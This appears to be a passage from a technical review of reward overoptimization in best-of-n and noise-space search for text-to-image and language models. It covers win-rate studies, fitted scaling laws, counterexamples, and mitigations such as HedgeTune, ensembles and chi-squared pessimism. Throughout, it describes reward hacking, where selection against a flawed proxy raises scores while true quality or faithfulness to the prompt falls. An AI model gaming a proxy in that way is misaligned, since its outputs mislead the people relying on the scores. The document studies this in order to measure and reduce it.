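Zhai and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to choose between images from MIRA and DNO, and counted "neither" or "both" as half a win. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic reward, MIRA's win rate was 80.3%. DNO had pushed the aesthetic score above 9 after 50 steps, so the result compares MIRA with a search that had run far too long to produce images the volunteers liked.

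Aesthetic scores also do not reliably distinguish clean images from broken ones. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of generated images. In each pair, one image had visible artefacts, such as duplicated limbs, and the other had none. The aesthetic predictor scored the clean image higher in only 84 pairs.

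On the larger model SDXL, the preference for MIRA over DNO shrank to 55.75%. This test also used a more varied set of 50 prompts and a different reward, HPSv2, which takes the prompt as input, so the change in model, prompts or reward could explain the smaller margin. On SDXL-Turbo, volunteers preferred MIRA to ReNO 63.35% of the time.

GPT-4o compared images from MIRA and best-of-50 for the 45 animals and chose MIRA's in 62% of comparisons for the aesthetic reward, 87% for brightness and 90% for darkness. But MIRA had three times as much time per image. When Zhai and colleagues cut its running time to match best-of-50's, which allowed about 16 gradient steps, the figures fell to 53%, 82% and 80%.

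The 53% win rate is 24 prompts out of 45, a result that chance alone would often produce. For a reward like the aesthetic score, the study gives no good reason to prefer MIRA to drawing 50 images and keeping the best. MIRA's wins on brightness and darkness are real, but they are weak evidence about drift because GPT-4o was judging the reward as well as the match with the prompt. Best-of-50 also reached a darkness of only 0.35, since Stable Diffusion seldom draws a very dark picture by chance. In the same test, MIRA won only 38% of comparisons on the aesthetic reward against the tempered particle method of Kim, Kim and Park.

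The study also can't show how the drift of the two approaches compares as computation grows. It includes best-of-n at n = 30, 40 and 50, but reports only rewards and win rates for n = 30 and 40. By the usual formula, the reference drift rises from 2.43 nats at n = 30 to 2.93 at n = 50, a range too narrow to reveal a trend even with measurements of the images.

The simplicity of the prompts limits all of these results. A single animal is easy to draw and check. MIRA also did well in GPT-4o's comparisons on prompts with two animals or an animal and an object, although on the animal-and-object prompts with the aesthetic reward, GPT-4o preferred it to best-of-50 in 55% of comparisons, with a standard error of ten points. None of these prompts specifies a number of objects or a particular arrangement, where an image can be partly wrong and still look right.

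### Nearby noises and nearby images

The case for penalising the image rather than the noise rests on a proposition: two noises can be close together while the images they lead to are far apart. Zhai and colleagues prove it with a toy generator whose image is a single number. In every step, the generator multiplies the number by θ, which is greater than 1, and adds fresh noise of spread σ. After many steps, the divergence between the images from two starting noises z₁ and z₂ is close to

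KL = (θ² − 1) · (z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²)

With σ = 1 and starting noises 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.015 nats for θ = 2 and 50 nats for θ = 100, so no single limit on the distance between noises keeps it small for every generator. For any one generator of this kind, the divergence still shrinks to zero as the noises come together. A safe distance therefore exists, but the proof shows that it may be tiny and is unknown in advance. Zhai and colleagues also show real cases where a very small change to Stable Diffusion's starting noise gave a clearly different image.

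This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, by which the images can't drift further than the noise does, because that inequality is about the divergence between two distributions of noises over many runs. The proposition is about the distance between two individual noises.

The one-pixel generator shows how the proposition and the inequality can both hold. It produces flies for positive noises and meadows for negative ones, so −0.01 gives a meadow and 0.01 gives a fly, even though the two noises are almost identical. The proposition allows this, and it is consistent with the inequality, which gives no useful bound for single noises. If a search draws standard Gaussian noises and adds 0.02 to each, the divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.0002 nats. The share of flies rises from 50% to only 50.8%, because the image changes only in the few runs that started just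 below zero.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that limits on the noise are insufficient. That is correct if the aim is a guarantee for each image, but it is less convincing as a description of practice, because DNO's regulariser is only one such limit and others have worked better. Hwang and Sung, who took the prompts for their aesthetic experiments from the same source of animal names, used a projection that protected the held-out scores on FLUX-schnell. On another one-step model, SANA-Sprint, the projection raised the aesthetic score from 6.79 to 8.16, while ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account, fell from 1.06 to 1.04.

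The results appear to depend heavily on how tightly the limit fits ordinary noise. Hwang and Sung's search on FLUX-schnell reached an aesthetic score of 8.91 when they constrained the spectrum in blocks of 16 frequencies, but only 7.88 when they constrained it as one block. HPSv2 was 0.296 without search, 0.299 with the smaller blocks and 0.262 with the single block. These results come from one-step generators, so they don't establish what a better noise limit would do for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 sampling steps.

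### Other measurements over increasing steps

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, ran much longer gradient searches, of 500 steps, on a one-step FLUX model with animal prompts and the aesthetic reward. They scored the images every 100 steps with HPSv2 and ImageReward. Without any limit on the noise, both held-out scores declined steadily while the aesthetic score rose.

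The paper's own penalty shuffles the noise at random, then checks that its entries have the right mean and variance and that no group of frequencies is too strong or too weak. With this penalty, the search kept the held-out scores up and reached a higher aesthetic score in the same number of steps. The number of steps alone therefore predicts drift poorly, even for one generator and one reward. The measurements cover quality and agreement with the prompt, but not the distance from the unsearched images.

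The choice of reward affects drift at least as much as the number of steps does. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales reran DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where its default is 100 gradient steps, and scored the images with ImageReward. When they optimised for PickScore, which depends on the prompt, PickScore rose from 0.218 to 0.289 and ImageReward rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.40. When they optimised for a small JPEG file, the average size fell from 81 to 30 kilobytes and ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −1.54.

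Their own method adjusts the vector that represents an empty text, leaving the noise and the prompt unchanged. At each step, Stable Diffusion makes one prediction with the prompt and one with this empty text, and exaggerates the difference between them. The method also penalises the squared change in the predictions. On the JPEG task, this reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, giving files of 34 kilobytes and an ImageReward of −0.89. Evidently, a penalty that can't go negative isn't enough to correct for a reward that favours empty pictures. Ramesh and Mardani likewise saw their all-white and single-colour images only with rewards that ignore the prompt.

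*NoiseTilt* (2026) reran DNO for 20 updates and reached an aesthetic score of 6.77, but it tested no other number of updates. *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* plots the noise, not the images, for two prompts and finds that the noise moves in a consistent direction as the reward rises.

Fine-tuning studies have published clearer figures on how scores change during training, though fine-tuning changes the generator's weights. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to raise only its CLIP score and recorded how that score and HPS, a human preference score, changed every 100 steps.

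| Training steps | CLIP score (target) | HPS (check) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% |

Almost all of the loss came between steps 200 and 300. The target rose over the first 200 steps with practically no loss, and a straight line fitted to those steps would have badly underestimated the loss that followed. If search on the noise behaves similarly, a few early measurements won't be enough to forecast its drift.

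## When more drift lowers true quality

Under best-of-n, reference drift grows with every extra draw, but true quality can rise, fall, or change direction along the way. The outcome depends on how good the proxy's top-ranked outputs are, because a long search selects from these. Most of the evidence comes from language models, for which the true reward is the overall quality of an answer. Prompt drift lowers this quality because an answer that ignores the question is a poor one, but false statements and bad writing lower it too.

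### The winner's curse

If the proxy reward is the true reward plus a random error, search can select an output because it is good or because its error is large and positive. The selected output's proxy score therefore overestimates its quality on average, as in Dalal and colleagues' account of beam search, even if the proxy is unbiased over ordinary outputs. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most.

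Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if quality and error are independent and Gaussian, selection raises each in proportion to its variance. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 outputs has an average proxy score of 3.55, half from quality and half from error. With 1,000 outputs, the average score rises to 4.58 and true quality rises from 1.77 to 2.29. In this simple case, the curse means that true quality rises only half as much as the proxy score, but more search does not lower it.

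Quality falls when bad outputs become more common towards the top of the ranking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this for questions with right and wrong answers, where both kinds have Gaussian rewards. A long search does harm when correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. For example, suppose a generator produces equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, with mean scores of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, respectively. Correct answers are then about twice as common as wrong ones at a score of 2, but wrong ones outnumber them by almost eight to one at a score of 5. A short search finds scores near 2 and improves accuracy, while a very long one finds scores near 5 and reduces it.

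The paper estimates where the change happens. With μ for the average scores, σ for the spreads, and c and w for correct and wrong answers, it is near

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

The formula puts the turning point at about 7 draws in the example, but at about 3,000 if the spread of the wrong answers is 1.25 instead of 1.5. The formula is rough, because it relies on the √(2 log n) approximation, which is poor for small n. Even so, a modest change in how the proxy scores wrong answers can evidently move the turning point by a large factor.

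### A fitted law for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton systematically measured the rise and fall of quality. Human judgments of hundreds of thousands of answers would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that answered a wide range of written instructions.

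For best-of-n, the average gold score followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·d), with d = √KL

where R is the gain over the unsearched generator, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later loss. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. It predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to data already in hand.

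The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β), and falls to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, with a gain of one standard deviation. The gain is still 0.66 at 60,000 draws and reaches zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Under this law, taking somewhat too many draws in a best-of-n search lowers quality only slightly, because drift grows so slowly with the number of draws.

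Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so strong selection lowered true quality less. The constants also depended on the amount of training data, but less regularly, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study identified no explicit law for this relationship. The generator's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from the search than a smaller one because it started from better answers, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

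According to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the winner's curse makes α smaller than the corresponding slope of the proxy score. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike those the proxy saw in training. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve:

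R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain or loss in gold score. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. A rule such as "stay below 10 nats" may suit one method but be far too loose or too strict for another.

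The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a generator on preference data without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, as in the best-of-n law, had a similar error.

These laws describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. One of the study's examples uses a 12-million-parameter proxy to search over answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

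| n | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer, a sponge, by the tenth draw and then replaced it with a tornado, which is a clear case of prompt drift. The gold score fell with that change but later recovered. The gold model is an imperfect judge too, since it rated the pothole above the sponge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name this as their main limitation, because their law covers the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

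### Four possible shapes

Khalaf and colleagues asked which shapes the curve of true reward can take in general, without fitting a formula to data. Let u be an output's proxy rank, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs at that rank. Under best-of-n, the average true reward of the returned output is

∫₀¹ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

Their theorem covers search methods with one adjustable parameter, such as n. It requires that raising the parameter always favours higher ranks over lower ones, and that the true reward is bounded. Best-of-n meets the first condition, as does Best-of-Poisson, its variant with a random number of draws. Under both conditions, as the parameter rises, the average true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. The slopes of r(u) at the two ends of the ranking determine which of four cases applies.

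| Case | Slope of r at the lowest ranks | Slope of r at the highest ranks | Average true reward as the search gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Up or flat | Up or flat | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Reward "grokking" | Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Down or flat | Down or flat | Falls throughout |

More search lowers true quality only if the true reward falls towards the top of the proxy's ranking. If the proxy ranks outputs correctly all the way up, more search always helps. Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking "inevitable", which is easy to misread as a claim about every proxy.

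A worked example shows how little has to go wrong. Suppose r(u) = u − 0.5·u⁵⁰. The true reward follows the proxy rank closely until about 0.94, then drops to 0.5 at the very top. The average true reward under best-of-n is

n/(n+1) − 0.5·n/(n+50)

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy rank | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 11 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
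| 30 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.52 |

Quality peaks near n = 11, while the proxy rank and the KL divergence keep growing. By 1,000 draws, almost all of the gain in quality is lost. Over ordinary outputs, the correlation between proxy rank and true reward is 0.99. Anyone who checked this proxy on a few dozen random outputs would probably call it excellent, because the fault lies in the top 6%.

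However, the theorem as stated is too broad. Its conclusion can fail because it doesn't limit how often the true reward may change direction along the ranking. One counterexample is r(u) = u − 0.8·u²⁰ + 0.8·u¹⁰⁰⁰, which dips near the top of the ranking and recovers at the very end. This function is bounded and slopes upwards at both ends, so according to the table, the average true reward under best-of-n should improve steadily. Instead, it rises to 0.68 at about five draws, falls to 0.39 at about 130, and climbs to 0.93 at 10,000.

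The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if r(u) itself changes direction at most once. The rate at which the average true reward changes with n is

∫₀¹ r′(u) · uⁿ · log(1/u) du

where r′(u) is the slope of the true reward at rank u. As n grows, the factor uⁿ gives the slopes at high ranks more weight relative to those at low ranks. If the slopes are positive up to some rank and negative above it, the integral can therefore change sign only once. That single turning point may also lie below n = 1, in which case quality falls from the first extra draw.

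### Finding the best n

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a way to find the turning point, called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards. The true rewards can come from a judge too expensive to use in every search, such as a much larger model. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the n at which the average true reward stops changing:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

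In practice, it replaces the integral with a sum over the sample, solves for the number of draws n with a standard root-finding method, and rounds the result. In the worked example the solution is 11.25, so it would choose 11 draws. For soft best-of-n, it keeps the number of draws fixed and adjusts the selection strength β. At the best β, a higher proxy rank no longer goes with a higher true reward among the outputs the search is likely to return.

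Solving the equation can give the worst n instead of the best, which happens when quality falls and then rises. A simpler check is to use the same data to estimate the average true reward at every n, with OpenAI's method of reusing one pool of outputs. This gives the whole curve, including any second turning point. Both approaches need enough true rewards for the highest-ranked outputs.

The first test of HedgeTune used an artificial fault in the proxy reward. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small language model and scored them with a reward model. They then reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring summaries, varying the affected share from the top 5% to the top 20%. True quality under best-of-n rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak. Even with only the top 5% affected, soft best-of-n with a tuned β did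 about 10% better than hard best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onwards. Because the researchers built in the fault, the experiment tests the remedy but is not evidence that real proxies have such faults.

The second test used proxies with faults of their own. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing such methods. A generator with 1.4 billion parameters produced 12,600 responses to each prompt. AlpacaFarm's own reward model, trained on human preferences, provided the true reward. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of that model's preferences. In half the conditions, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained each version from four random starts and tested it on 800 prompts.

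With some proxies, quality rose and then fell as n grew. This happened even without label noise but was more pronounced with it. With others, quality fell from the start, so the best choice was not to search. In a few runs, quality stayed flat or fell over small and medium n, then rose at large n. Where quality peaked, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β reached the same peak and then stayed nearly level as n increased. Khalaf and colleagues also report that tuning reduced reward hacking on two benchmarks with checkable answers, MMLU Pro and GPQA, with proxies of up to 8 billion parameters.

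### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a large gain in proxy reward need not reflect any real improvement, even if the search stays close to the reference distribution. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the proxy reward of the generator's outputs exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that one draw in a billion scores above 1,000. A method could return such an output once in a thousand runs and otherwise behave exactly like the generator. Outputs above 1,000 average 1,500, so the average proxy reward would rise by 1.5, with a KL divergence from the generator of only 0.013 nats. Returning rarer outputs can raise the average more with less divergence. If the method instead returns an output above one million once in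 10,000 runs, the average rises by 150 and the divergence is 0.003 nats.

True quality hardly changes in either case, because nearly all runs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some distribution achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality has a light tail, almost all of the gain is error. The same method fails when the reward has a light tail. If the chance of the reward exceeding t were e^(−t), raising the average by 1 this way would require about 1 nat of KL divergence, however extreme the outputs.

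The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that a particular search will find them. Best-of-n, for example, spreads its drift over the whole ranking. A second result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* covers a search closer to best-of-n, which accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The result applies when error and quality are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of an ordinary output, so the winner's curse alone can cancel all the benefit of the search. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

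Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for text, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly Gaussian, and one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that returning it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of drift and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest that heavy tails aren't a problem for current text rewards of this kind, though the tests measured the rewards and not their errors. A bounded reward rules the problem out, but clipping an unbounded reward can make it less accurate.

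If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should keep rising, so the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured has no obvious cause when tails are light. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. They describe a proxy that is correct on average at every level of quality but has errors only for middling outputs. Almost all of the highest scores then belong to middling outputs with large errors, so stronger selection can't find the excellent ones. The worked example above has the same problem, because its errors are concentrated at the top of the ranking.

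### Using several reward models

If one reward model overrates an output, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five proxies on the same data from different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest of the five, or the average minus λ times their variance. Khalaf and colleagues later reused the responses produced in this study.

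Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another answer 1.8. Averaging ranks the first answer higher, 2 to 1.8. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, 1.8 to 1. So does the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which reduces the first answer's score to 0. With averaging, a single mistaken model can decide the winner if its mistake is large enough, which the other two rules are designed to prevent.

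Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws (about 8.4 nats) and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles finished about 30% above the average single proxy when the labels were clean and about 75% above it when 25% of the labels were wrong. Part of this advantage comes from comparing them at the largest n, where single proxies had already passed their peak. Within this range, quality did not decline when the ensemble used its lowest score or a variance penalty, but it did decline with the plain average when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of four models did nearly as well as those of five, and combining larger proxies also helped.

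True quality didn't decline within 12,500 draws, but it could still decline with more. All five models also shared their training data and pretrained starting point, so they may share some mistakes, and no way of combining their scores can detect a mistake they all make. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also found that the correlation between the models' errors is a key factor. Its method takes a weighted sum of the generator's own log-probability and several reward scores. Like HedgeTune, it needs some true-reward data, in this case a small set of outputs used to tune the weights. The tuned combination kept improving with more samples and did better than best-of-n with various single reward models.

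Yu, Wu and Block, in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), try to make large n safe by penalizing unusual outputs. They train a small network to predict the features of familiar responses, then lower an output's reward when the network predicts its features badly. They prove that selecting on this adjusted reward can beat ordinary best-of-n, but only in a simplified setting with a linear true reward and fairly strong assumptions. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-n is already optimal for win rate if n is well chosen, but is vulnerable to reward hacking if n is too large. The paper proposes a variant that limits how far the search may stray from the reference. When that limit is set correctly, the variant matches the best achievable performance, and extra draws no longer make the result worse.

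## How much search a reward model can support, and whether it can be forecast

The amount of preference data used to train a reward model limits how much true quality a search can gain from it, and this limit rises very slowly as the data grow. If the top of the reward distribution has a regular shape, a pilot of a few dozen outputs can give a rough forecast of the proxy reward that a much larger search will reach. Forecasting true quality or agreement with the prompt also requires checking the outputs that the reward ranks highest.

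### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Reward models for text usually learn from comparisons between pairs of responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no simple law for the effect of the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simplified model of the problem.

The model assumes a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the stock relevant (p is a share here, not the reference distribution). A judge compares M pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will come up. The search uses the results to pick a relevant response, while staying within K nats of a reference that ignores the rewards. Its average gain in true reward over the reference is at most

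σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit therefore depends on whichever is smaller, the drift the search may use or the logarithm of the relevant data.

The drift part is the limit that Mroueh proved for any Gaussian-like quantity, and the proof is short. The average of any quantity f under the search is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference. If f is t times the gain, the reference average of e^f is at most exp(t²σ²/2), so the average gain under the search is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

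The data part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM are relevant to an average prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so choosing one of them brings no gain on average. Even with the exact reward of every compared response, a search could only pick the best of roughly 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussian numbers is at most σ√(2·log(2pM)). The 1 in the formula covers prompts for which the best option gives no gain.

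The paper also constructs a case that comes close to this limit. Take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which needs no more than M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. For each prompt, draw up to e^K of the relevant responses at random and return the highest-ranked. Picking one of s candidates costs at most log s nats, so the search stays within K. It gains as much as best-of-s with a perfect judge, which for large budgets approaches

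σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(p·√(2M)) } )

Nearly the same result holds when the judge makes mistakes, mostly between responses of similar quality. The search then ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one won.

For a fixed p and very large M, the two formulas differ by a factor of at most about √2. With less data, they can differ by more. At M = 300,000 and p = 1%, with no limit on drift, the first formula gives 4.2σ and the second gives 2.0σ.

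These formulas give the point at which further search stops helping, which may not be where it starts to do harm. The proxy in the construction scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the average proxy reward of any search equals its average true reward, so allowing more drift can't lower quality. Trained reward models don't have this property, and a long search against them can make outputs worse.

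### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter judge

The gold judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public site for comparing chatbots. The judge compared the responses to each prompt in 300 separate pairs, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 draws (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

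This peak grew in line with √(log M). The formula a + b·√(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation for the three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for growth in proportion to √M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. When noise changed a third of the judge's labels, the formula still explained around 95 to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

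The evidence is therefore good for strongly diminishing returns but weaker for the square root specifically. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. Over the range tested, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is nearly linear in log M, so the two are hard to tell apart. For the larger proxies with exact labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

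The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the theory behind it. Its test prompts and responses were all new. In the theory, comparisons give no information about a response that nobody compared, so the gain would have been zero. The trained proxies did better because they generalise from one response to another. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, at whatever n it occurred, so they don't test how K and M act together. The true rewards weren't exactly Gaussian either, with a longer tail of low scores than of high ones for all four prompts that the researchers examined.

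### From comparisons to draws

Converting the limit into a number of draws is an inference from the bounds, not a result in the paper. The drift of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so it reaches log(2pM) when n is about 5.4·pM, and log(p·√(2M)) when n is about 3.8·p·√M. The useful number of draws should therefore grow as a power of M between one half and one.

If p is 10%, the two values are about 21 and 1,600 draws with 3,000 comparisons, and about 210 and 160,000 draws with 300,000 comparisons. This hundredfold increase in data raises the upper limit on the gain only from 3.6σ to 4.7σ. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so the growth rates are more useful than the values. They suggest that doubling the preference data can justify between 1.4 and 2 times as many draws.

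### Coverage and the error of the reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the reward model's average error instead of its training data. Their results also depend on coverage, which measures how likely the generator is to produce good responses. For a target distribution π* of good responses and the reference p, they define

C = E_π*[ π*(x) / p(x) ]

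If 10% of ordinary answers are correct, and the target gives only correct answers in their usual proportions, every ratio is 10, so C is 10. A low C means good coverage. The error ε² is the average squared difference between the proxy and the true reward over ordinary outputs.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most

Rmax · C/n + √( n·ε² )

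where rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can make any output up to n times more likely. The average squared error over the returned outputs can then be up to n times ε², and the average error up to √(n·ε²).

For example, suppose one output in 10,000 is worthless, but the proxy gives it the top score of 1 and scores every other output correctly. The error ε is then only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns the bad output in 1% of runs, while best-of-10,000 returns it in 63%.

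Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow like √(n·ε²), so best-of-n has no general protection against large n. These are worst cases among reward models with the same average error. A model whose errors lie mostly among low-ranked outputs can support far more draws, but ε alone doesn't distinguish it from a worst case.

The best n in this analysis is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). The same paper also proves that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C·ε²), which is proportional to ε. For an ε of 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001, so best-of-n can be about ten times worse than the best achievable, even with a well-chosen n. Best-of-n comes close to the best achievable when none of the ratios π*(x)/p(x) is very large.

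### Selection with a chi-squared penalty

To close this gap, Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · max{ 0, (r(x) − λ)/b }

where r is the proxy reward, b sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution maximises the average proxy reward minus b times the chi-squared divergence, ½·E_p[(q/p − 1)²]. For small drifts the chi-squared divergence is close to the KL divergence, but it grows much faster when a search makes rare outputs many times more likely.

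The method works in three steps:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max{0, (r − λ)/b} average one over these responses.
3. Go through n responses in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

If the search accepts none, it returns one more ordinary draw.

The weights in the chi-squared version rise linearly with the reward, whereas those of the tilted distribution rise exponentially. This makes a large difference when the reward is badly wrong. In the earlier example, 1% of ordinary outputs violate the prompt, and the reward gives them 1 and everything else 0. At β = 10, the tilted distribution contains 99.6% violations. With the same penalty per unit of divergence (b = 0.1), the chi-squared version contains 10.9%. The drawback is that a rare kind of output that really was better would also be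 limited to 10.9%.

With b close to ε/√C, the guaranteed shortfall matches the best achievable up to a constant, however large n becomes. True quality may still decline somewhat as n grows if the search was doing better than its guarantee. The right b depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so in practice someone has to tune it.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-8,192 on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, using four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to ordinary sampling on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark.

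| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The uncertainty is about one point on GSM8K and four on MATH, so only the OASST result on GSM8K shows a clear advantage. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers picked its best b but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suggest that the two methods scored similarly because answers in these tests are either right or wrong. The ratio π*(x)/p(x) is then the same for every correct answer, and best-of-n already does well in that case.

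### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The chi-squared penalty treats all rare outputs alike. The method of Yu and colleagues instead penalises individual responses that look unfamiliar. It selects on

r(x) − λ · ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

where T(x) stands for the reward model's internal features of a response and P(x) for a small network's prediction of them. The method rescales both parts to have the same spread.

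Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. They trained the small network only on the generator's own answers to GSM8K problems, so the tests on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and BigBench-Hard (a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks) also show whether the network works beyond GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

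| Selection on | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
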